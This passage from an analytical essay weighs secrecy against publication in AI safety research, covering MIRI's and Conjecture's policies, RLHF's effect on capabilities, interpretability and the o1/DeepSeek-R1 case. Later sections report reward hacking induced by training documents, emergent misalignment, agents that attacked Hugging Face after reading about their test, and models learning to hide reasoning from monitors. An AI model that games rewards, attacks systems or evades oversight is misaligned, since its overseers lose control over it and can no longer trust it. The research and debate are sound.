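His other reasons were mostly about speed. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from them. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, but most scientists were better off waiting for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, which are a poor guide to whether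 their work improved.

Soares did not intend the secrecy to last forever. MIRI might later share a finding with the public, other closed research groups, or an AI project that was committed to the common good and took security seriously enough. But it wanted to see the results before choosing a developer to trust.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, attract donors and get useful criticism, and people outside MIRI would lose insights they could have built on. On balance, he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

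### What came of the research

The policy did not stop MIRI from raising money or hiring. MIRI reported in *2018 in review* (2019) that it had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected to add more, although most of that period came before the announcement. In 2020 it received more than $6 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and skipped a formal winter fundraiser. A new group without an established reputation or a large funder would probably have had more trouble.

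In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly. He did not know whether they had carried out the research poorly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

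This does not show that secrecy caused the failure. Ambitious research often fails, and Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes, though poor execution could include missing a mistake that an outsider would have caught. The outcome counts somewhat against his prediction of faster progress, but nobody knows how fast the same people would have progressed if they had worked openly.

It is even harder to tell whether the policy prevented any harm. The most capable AI systems of the following years used gradient descent, so MIRI's ideas for replacing it would probably have been little immediate use to the companies building those systems. But people who make that judgement have the benefit of hindsight and have not seen the ideas, and a method that fails to make AI safe might still make it more capable. Secrecy also hides failures, so another group could spend years on the same approach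 without knowing that MIRI had tried it.

Researchers inside MIRI may also not have known what their colleagues were working on. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 recalls being told not to ask other researchers about their projects, since an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Staff were supposed to ask an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. This is one critical account of the period before the public announcement. If it is accurate, the rule worked against one of the policy's main benefits, that researchers could think aloud with their colleagues. *A quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* describes the ideal as a single organisation where the best researchers gather and share their work with each other but not with outsiders, and criticises MIRI for not living up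 to its potential to be one.

In 2018 Soares thought MIRI was better suited to research than to persuading people, but in its 2024 strategy update MIRI ranked policy and public communication above research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. One staff member dissented, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

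GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led some people at MIRI to think that dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. This view weakens one of the original reasons for secrecy. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that if existing methods were nearly sufficient, MIRI's insights would have little time to influence capabilities research, so there would be less reason to hide them.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

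Conjecture, an alignment start-up whose founders came from the open-source group EleutherAI, published more detailed rules in July 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information hazards ("infohazards") that could speed up the arrival of powerful AI. Examples include code that trains models faster and even the fact that Conjecture is interested in a published technique, because its interest might draw others' attention.

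| Level | Who could know | How a project could move |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | To private, if every member of the project and the infohazard coordinator agreed |
| Private | Chosen groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | To public, if every member agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved |
| Public | Anyone | To secret in rare cases, though Conjecture assumed it could never fully take information back |

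A private project could also become secret if someone persuaded the coordinator and, in most cases, the project's leader. Connor Leahy, the head of the company, was the coordinator and knew every secret. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing.

Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it kept secrets even from its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. The calculation assumes that one person's leak does not make another's more likely.

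Readers who discussed Conjecture's policy worried that it would be slow. One disliked requiring everyone's agreement and warned that outside reviewers could take months over a decision that should take days. The same reader pointed out that if only the head of the company knows every secret, he has nobody to discuss its overall strategy with. Another noticed that the more people in the company knew a secret, the harder it would be to declassify. The rules were also much clearer about who decides than about how to tell whether an idea is dangerous.

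Conjecture recognised that secrecy could isolate its staff, many of whom socialised mainly with colleagues, and considered giving secret projects a trusted support person who knew only the general idea. It also wanted access to secrets to carry no status. But the researcher Beren (2023) wrote in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that in AI safety organisations such access often became a mark of rank, and that leaders could avoid questions by claiming to have reasons too dangerous to share. He had worked at Conjecture, though his essay does not name any organisation.

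### Kosoy's call for shared rules

Two years before Conjecture published its policy, Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, had asked alignment researchers to agree on when to publish and what to do with everything else. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to work this out alone. Some organisations might already have had rules, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them. She listed several considerations:

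- A result that brings powerful AI sooner may still be worth publishing if it makes a good outcome more likely.
- Researchers should usually avoid starting work that they could not publish. But they may discover the danger only later, and dangerous knowledge can do more good than harm if they contain it.
- While no single group is likely to build safe advanced AI alone, researchers should publish most results. Once one group might manage it, there is more reason for secrecy.
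- The rules should cover extreme cases, because these may be rare but have the most serious consequences.

Kosoy also wanted the rules to say whom a researcher should consult and what precautions to take when testing a new algorithm, with stricter precautions for more promising algorithms. She did not claim to have the answers, but in the discussion that followed she suggested judging a result by how much it contributes to a missing ingredient of powerful AI, how practical it is, and how surprising it would be to others.

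Commenters suggested compromises, such as publishing under a pseudonym, or publishing normally but doing nothing to attract attention. One recommended always consulting a few senior colleagues, so that the least cautious person does not decide for everybody. Another thought the wider machine-learning community should help write any rules. Kosoy replied that she wanted to withhold results from that community.

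One commenter proposed comparing a result's contribution to alignment with its contribution to capabilities. Suppose the world produces 1 unit of alignment knowledge for every 10 units of capability, and AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability. Publishing a result that adds 20 units of capability brings that point closer, so the world loses the 2 units of alignment knowledge it would have produced in the meantime. Publishing helps only if the result itself adds more than 2 units of alignment knowledge. In general, a result that adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capability should be published only if *a*/*c* is greater than the same ratio for all future research.

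Kosoy noted, however, that a researcher whose results are usually much better than the world's average should withhold one that is only slightly better than average. Publishing it would use up time in which their other work could have done more good.

### The case for publishing almost nothing

The most committed advocates of secrecy think alignment researchers should share almost no ideas about AI in public. They point out that far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe. Capabilities researchers will therefore be the first to use a published insight, because they have more people to notice it and more computing power to exploit it. A company that learns how its models work, for example, will use that knowledge to build stronger ones. Like Bostrom, these advocates worry about drawing attention to ideas already in print, and they add that calling an idea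 dangerous reveals that it is powerful.

Advocates of withholding work by default admit that secrecy would slow alignment research. They accept this because they care whether alignment is solved before someone builds superintelligence, not how quickly it is solved. They recommend sharing ideas privately with trusted researchers or, failing that, with nobody. Their position is almost the reverse of the trust argument, since it assumes the leading developers will use whatever they learn to make the situation worse.

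However, the fact that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers is not enough to justify secrecy. Suppose an idea makes every researcher in both fields 1% more productive. Capabilities research gains far more in total, but it was already moving much faster. Both fields speed up by the same proportion, so when AI becomes dangerous, alignment research will have got just as far as it would have without the idea. The argument for secrecy holds only if capabilities researchers gain proportionally more.

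Publishing an idea may well help capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers have more money to test an idea and apply it at scale, while alignment may require a longer series of steps that each depend on the last. Faster progress in capabilities also leaves governments less time to prepare, and an idea about neural networks doesn't help them pass laws faster. But the effect will differ from one idea to another, which is a reason to judge them individually.

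### Objections to secrecy

Many sceptics doubt that alignment researchers often have ideas worth hiding. New ideas in machine learning are plentiful, and most do not work. Capabilities researchers ignore most of them unless someone provides strong evidence or has an excellent reputation, so the valuable secret is usually which ideas work. Beren had often heard people call an idea extremely dangerous, then found that it had been in print for years and had produced mixed results. Academics rarely publish failures, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students have already tried and abandoned.

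Beren would therefore call something an infohazard only if there was strong evidence that it substantially improved capabilities, worked in real systems at scale, was not already well known in the field and had no bearing on safety. To show that something meets this demanding standard, a researcher would generally have to run the experiments, which is itself capabilities research.

It would also miss some dangerous ideas. A commenter on *the problem with infohazards as a concept* argued that some ideas are compact and hard to find, but would let others make great progress through routine work if they leaked. If powerful AI requires several new discoveries, the first may also do nothing impressive until someone makes the others, just as an early rocket engine would not improve an aeroplane. Publishing any one of these discoveries is therefore less dangerous in the short term, but a lack of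 impressive results does not show that an idea is safe.

If others will soon publish the same idea anyway, publishing it now does little harm, but alignment researchers also lose little by waiting and can work on something else in the meantime. Some therefore keep an idea to themselves until someone else publishes it, then openly discuss its consequences for safety. This works less well for ideas that are useful mainly for alignment, since few people elsewhere are looking for them.

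The clearest drawback of secrecy is that someone who hides an idea may never learn that it is old or wrong. Beren thinks this makes people overrate their secrets, and that little restrains them, because claiming a dangerous idea brings prestige and nobody can check it. Honest researchers who publish nothing, by contrast, get no public credit for good work and have less to show an employer or funder.

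Sharing with a trusted circle solves only part of the problem. Its members may be too busy to assess every idea, and it will not include most of the people who could eventually contribute. Beren gives the example of Albert Einstein, who made his early discoveries as a patent clerk far from the centre of physics. He could not have made them if a few elite professors had kept the physics of the time to themselves. The same applies to students who might join the field after reading its published work.

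Frontier companies can work in secret more easily than a small non-profit can, because they have many researchers who can check each other's work. Tan (2026) suspects in *Notes* that these companies already have a good deal of alignment research that they can never publish because it would reveal how they train their models. He offers little direct evidence beyond the fact that Anthropic gave few details about shaping Claude's motivations. If he is right, independent researchers who also withhold their work leave newcomers with even less to learn from.

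## Published safety research that also made models more capable

MIRI and Conjecture withheld ideas partly because they feared that companies would use them to build more powerful AI. Most safety researchers publish, and how companies have used their work is evidence of whether that fear was justified. The most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

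### From video clips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring behaviour, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table, where a simple scoring rule will often reward behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the person who wanted a clean table. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this problem to the danger of misaligned AI, and wrote in the same paper that solving it could also greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do.

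Their method has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. A person watches pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the system to get high scores from the reward model.

If two clips have total scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. The reward model can then score new behaviour by itself, so people had to assess less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

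*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

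The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often in tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

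The result measures what contractors liked, mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers, so it does not show that the small model knew more than the large one. On some standard tests of reading and translation, RLHF at first made the models worse, and the researchers had to mix in ordinary training text to recover most of the loss. RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use. That still matters for the pace of AI development, because investors care whether a product works, not whether its abilities are new. It also matters for misuse, since InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when told to be as biased as possible.

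OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model had finished its main training early that year. ChatGPT came out in November, and the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January.

### Christiano and his critics

In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of this work before leaving OpenAI in 2021, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if someone did. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same technical parts as RLHF. He thought it was hard to work on advanced alignment problems without first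 solving the basic ones, and that until someone had built RLHF, it was hard to persuade others that it would fail in some subtle way.

Paul Christiano accepted that his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had sped up AI, but he thought the effect was small. He argued that simpler methods worked nearly as well and that other people would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed ahead more abruptly when they noticed.

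Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect on AI development at about $10 billion of extra investment. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company that had set up its own RLHF system, and it had many of the same people. He also recalled RLHF researchers arguing beforehand that RLHF could not be a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise companies would already have been working on it.

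Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a free, convenient assistant, released when the public had not yet noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have found this out by the time GPT-4 was released. He also doubted the claim that nobody else would have built RLHF. He believed John Schulman's team had made ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka doubted that Schulman was an independent example, because he thought Schulman was also partly motivated by safety.

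Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first appeared to. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that an extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He also guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful per dollar as average AI spending, because more of it went directly towards building very general systems. He also worried about a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

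OpenAI's models offer some evidence of how much RLHF contributed. Days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003. It had used reinforcement learning, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, whereas the previous version had learned by imitating human answers and highly rated model answers. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Because the older version also depended on people rating a model's answers, the comparison tests the reinforcement learning step but not human feedback as a whole. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions.

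Habryka's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the alternative to RLHF produced a much worse product.

Schulman later gave a more informed answer in Patel's interview *John Schulman*. He said that someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. It would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's answers and trained it on the corrections, which he said would look "a bit more like RL". He was judging his own work, but his answer supports Christiano's view that there was a substitute, and suggests that it would have needed a lot of human feedback.

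Further training of this kind became more important as the models improved. Schulman said GPT-4 had gained about 100 points on a chess-style rating since its release, mostly from work done after the main training. A gap of that size means people prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his own early work but not what others later built on it.

If an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk of disaster by 1 percentage point, the hypothetical figure used earlier for Anthropic, four weeks of acceleration would add about 0.08 points. RLHF would have to reduce the risk by more than that to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured whether it did, and Christiano's case for the benefits is only qualitative. One critic argued that the work made no difference if others would have invented RLHF anyway. Christiano answered that most research has an effect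 by making something happen sooner. That is reasonable, but it also applies to the harm. Researchers did gain years to study the method's failures, and by 2026 some of those failures were happening in other people's computers.

### When to publish interpretability research

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and its mechanistic branch tries to work out the model's computations. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe how such research could make models more capable. A finding could improve a model directly, inspire someone else's design, or provide tools that let developers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two designs that interpretability had inspired, but of no direct improvements.

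They did not find this record very reassuring, because interpretability had achieved little for safety either, and they expected its usefulness for safety and capabilities to grow together. They also thought a few findings would have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

They advised varying the audience. A finding can go to a few trusted colleagues, then to an alignment forum, a public preprint and finally a conference, where most readers care more about capabilities. They thought basic insights into how networks work needed the most caution, methods for detecting what a model represents needed less, and further examples of a known mechanism needed very little. This approach is much closer to ordinary scientific practice than secrecy by default is.

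The researchers consulted about publication disagreed. Neel Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish, because anything harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. He opposed secrecy in a young field and thought newcomers worried far too much. Another researcher expected that reliably detecting deception would require understanding GPT-2 well enough to write an equally good program by hand. Someone who understood models that well could probably also make much better ones. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks easier to interpret usually make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those methods.

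Although Nate Soares had introduced MIRI's secrecy policy, he guessed in 2023 that interpretability research was not close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to help prevent disaster, it would discover serious improvements in capabilities first, and would need to stop publishing before making those discoveries. He wanted researchers at different organisations to share results freely within a network whose members promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought that capabilities researchers should stop publishing long before interpretability researchers did.

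Soares gave no test for recognising when that time had come. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that a few results have most of the impact, researchers may get no warning from the minor results that precede a dangerous one. A network like the one Soares proposed would at least let someone show a result to knowledgeable people before deciding whether to publish it.

### What induction heads contributed to later designs

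The best-documented influence of interpretability on capabilities began with research on induction heads, parts of language models that copy patterns from earlier in a text. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie and the word "Marie" appears again, induction heads help the model predict "Curie". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described these heads and argued that they explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

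Nearly all language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of text with every earlier piece. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the computation for attention. State space models need less computation because they carry a fixed-size summary through the text, but they had been worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the pattern Olsson had described to find out why. In their first test, a special symbol appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. A second test, associative recall, uses several pairs of symbols.

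Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the first test. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs could not reliably recall what followed a particular event or compare distant parts of a text. They designed H3 to do both. The table shows accuracy on the two tests and perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary web text.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
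|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer, which suggests that the tests had revealed a real weakness. But Gated State Spaces, which had nearly failed the induction test, did almost as well as H3 once it had two attention layers. A designer who didn't know about induction heads could therefore have got most of the improvement by keeping a couple of attention layers. Fu and colleagues also took associative recall from older work, so they could have reached much the same idea without the work on induction heads.

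The influence continued in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which used an induction test and a selective copying task to show that earlier state space models treated every word in the same way. The Mamba model adjusts its calculations to the input, so it can keep relevant information and ignore the rest. In Gu and Dao's tests, a 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. *Geometric SSM* (2025) later extended the induction test to patterns several symbols long.

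This shows that published interpretability research shaped the questions designers asked. They might have succeeded without it, since the weakness of state space models on language was well known and many groups were trying to fix it. In *Interpretability externalities case study*, a discussion of H3, Chan said he knew of no capabilities advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew. He wrote this before Mamba, which is a stronger candidate for such an advance than H3.

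A critic in the same discussion replied that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment, and that more people had tried to use it for capabilities. He recommended studying models' values, because findings about values are less likely to help with anything else. One example was a technique for steering a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Another commenter objected that narrow research may miss problems nobody has thought of. He or she also doubted that an insight must help capabilities more just because progress there is easier, because a new way forward may help people who have none much more than people who already have many.

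Whether interpretability research has improved capabilities also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, includes informal studies of attention and credits them with many fundamental improvements to models. By that broader definition, interpretability research has clearly improved capabilities, but many of the people doing it set out to improve models.

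### Descriptions of misbehaviour as training data

Safety research can also affect models without anyone applying it, because companies train language models on text from the internet, including articles about how AI might misbehave. In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training on such articles could encourage the misbehaviour they describe, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do.

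The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, generated two large sets of documents, one saying that Claude often engages in reward hacking and the other saying that it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. They trained models of five sizes on the documents and checked whether the models misled users, flattered users' political views or exploited flaws in the code that graded the models' work. Training on the first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking in the largest model, while training on the second reduced it. After training on the first set, the largest models' reasoning also referred to their reward several per cent of the time, up from less than 1%.

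Hu and colleagues described the work as preliminary, and their set-up was close to a worst case. The larger set contained about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 112,000 articles of a thousand words each, though most of the effect appeared after training on 59 million. Anthropic's ordinary training in being helpful, honest and harmless then removed the increase.

This gives researchers little reason to keep most threats secret. One person describing a new threat adds far too little text to reproduce the experiment, and a threat that appears in tens of thousands of articles is already public. But much larger models might learn from fewer documents. One proposed compromise is to discuss threats privately only if they are new, hard to think of or exceptionally harmful. Independent researchers would then know less, though, about the dangers that leading groups consider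 most serious.

A later Anthropic experiment, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), suggests that how people write about reward hacking may also matter. Models that learned to cheat in training also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Anthropic's researchers added one line to the training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but their misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

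The researchers' explanation is that models learn from their original training text that cheating and other bad behaviour go together. A model that learns to cheat therefore picks up other bad behaviour too, unless its instructions make cheating seem innocent. The experiment changed the instructions but not the original text, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. If the explanation is right, companies can deal with much of the problem during training without asking anyone to stop writing about it.

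Companies could also filter such text out of their training data. A developer of the software behind several alignment forums considered adding an option to show posts only to logged-in users, which would keep out automated collectors but not most interested people. Hobbhahn and Chan expected that no filter would be completely reliable. Filtering also cannot stop a model from reading something later, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they read the paper about their test. Hobbhahn and Chan had recommended keeping some safety tests in reserve so that developers could not train models to pass them, and the attack is another reason to do so.

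### Whether published safety methods spread

The main argument for publishing a safety method is that other developers may adopt it. RLHF is the clearest success, since it spread from OpenAI and DeepMind to most companies that make chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues explain that this was likely because RLHF had a low "alignment tax", their term for much the same thing as Karnofsky's safety tax, and because customers liked the result.

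The safety methods most likely to spread on their own are therefore often those that also improve the product, and these are the ones most likely to speed up AI development. A method that only reduces risk avoids this problem, but a careless company has less reason to use it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* raises this concern, but concedes that the research could still help if even the worst companies adopted enough of it to become safer than a typical company would have been without it.

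Inoculation prompting is a promising case because it requires only one line of text. It is also an example of research spreading between organisations, since Anthropic's researchers built on a 2025 finding by an outside group, Jan Betley and colleagues, that what a bad action means during training affects how a model behaves elsewhere. There is much less public evidence of one frontier developer adopting a rival's safety method in 2025 or 2026. Adoption could be more common than this evidence suggests, because companies rarely describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to tell. Karnofsky's hope that competitors will copy Anthropic's safeguards therefore remains largely unconfirmed.

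### Christiano's case for publishing what models can do

Christiano supported publishing another kind of safety work, tests of dangerous capabilities. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), a post about AI agents built from language models, he urged the testing group that later became METR to release more of its results. He had helped to start the group. He argued that companies that underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. He also argued that people who already build AI know its abilities well, so the information is most useful to everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

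Part of Christiano's reasoning was that progress made now leaves fewer easy improvements for later. If better agents brought powerful AI forward by one day, he guessed that slower progress later would give back half a day. He also guessed that a day of safety research would by then be worth about twice as much as a day now, so the half day regained would make up for the full day lost. But he thought the amount regained could be anywhere from nothing to 0.9 days. On his figures, the result could range from the loss of a full day to a gain worth 0.8 of a day.

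Christiano also argued that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can understand. He thought they might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. The Hugging Face attack makes this look too optimistic, although those agents had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, which he considered more dangerous than combining simple steps. The attack also supports his main argument, because OpenAI's staff had underestimated what the agents could do.

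Bostrom's analysis favours publishing capabilities while keeping methods private, but this is harder for a testing group than for a company. To find out what a model can do, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and describing how they did so may help others build better agents. When the group published its first results for GPT-4 and Claude, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually release much more of both, even if that meant publishing small improvements in agent design.

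## How long a withheld method stays unknown: OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

A developer that publishes what its model can do but hides the method keeps its advantage only until someone else finds a method that works as well. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with its weights and a paper describing the training.

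### What OpenAI gave away

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and with o1-preview, the early version that customers could use the day the post was published. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports R1's results on the same tests. The percentages are for one attempt at each question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
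| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

The two companies simulated the programming contests differently, so small differences in rating mean little. DeepSeek compared R1 with a mid-December version of o1, which scored 79.2% on the AIME. By that comparison, DeepSeek was only about five weeks behind.

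OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training data and the model's size, but rivals could still learn a good deal from its announcement. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the method and published two charts showing that accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more computing power for training and with more time for the model to think. These showed rivals that the approach worked and that more money would probably improve it further. OpenAI also described habits that training had produced, such as noticing mistakes and trying another approach when stuck, and printed several complete examples of the model's reasoning.

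Customers otherwise saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the full reasoning for the sake of user experience, competitive advantage and safety. The safety reason was that it wanted to be able to check the raw reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. Such checks work only if the model can write anything in its reasoning, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it did not want to show customers reasoning without that training. The monitors that OpenAI failed to run before the Hugging Face attack read this kind of reasoning.

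DeepSeek showed users R1's reasoning, and in the last stage of training it penalised the model for harmful content in its reasoning as well as in its answers. The penalty makes the reasoning safer to publish, but the model may also learn to leave out what a monitor most needs to see.

### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It gave an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program could check, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The experiment used no human examples of reasoning and, unlike RLHF, no reward model.

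The algorithm, which DeepSeek had published in early 2024, compares several answers to the same problem. To score each answer, it subtracts the group's average reward from that answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0, the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

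R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, added examples of other tasks and trained on the resulting set of about 800,000.
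4. It applied reinforcement learning to all kinds of requests, using learned human preferences where no program could check the answer.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could safely use learned preferences in the fourth stage only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. The fourth stage is a form of RLHF, so DeepSeek, too, was using a method that began as alignment research.

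Hiding the method after the announcement delayed DeepSeek by less than 130 days, because DeepSeek would still have needed time to train a model if OpenAI had published the method in September. But OpenAI had already been using the method for months before it announced anything, and its silence then may have gained it more time than its later refusal to give details. DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics, but the announcement gave it a strong reason to do more.

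### What publication changed

R1 gave outsiders a strong reasoning model to examine in detail. It also let them check the central claim in OpenAI's announcement, because R1-Zero showed publicly that reinforcement learning could produce large gains in reasoning. Researchers have since studied where those gains come from. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), for example, reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning added new ability only when earlier training had left room for it and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Findings like this help people predict how far the method will go, which outsiders could hardly have worked out from OpenAI's two charts.

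The method also improved safety. On a test of how well a model resists the most effective known tricks for getting dangerous help, GPT-4o scored 22% and o1-preview scored 84%. OpenAI attributed the gain to having the model reason about its safety rules. OpenAI therefore also kept a safety improvement from its competitors by keeping the method secret, though some of them might have used the method only for the gains in capability.

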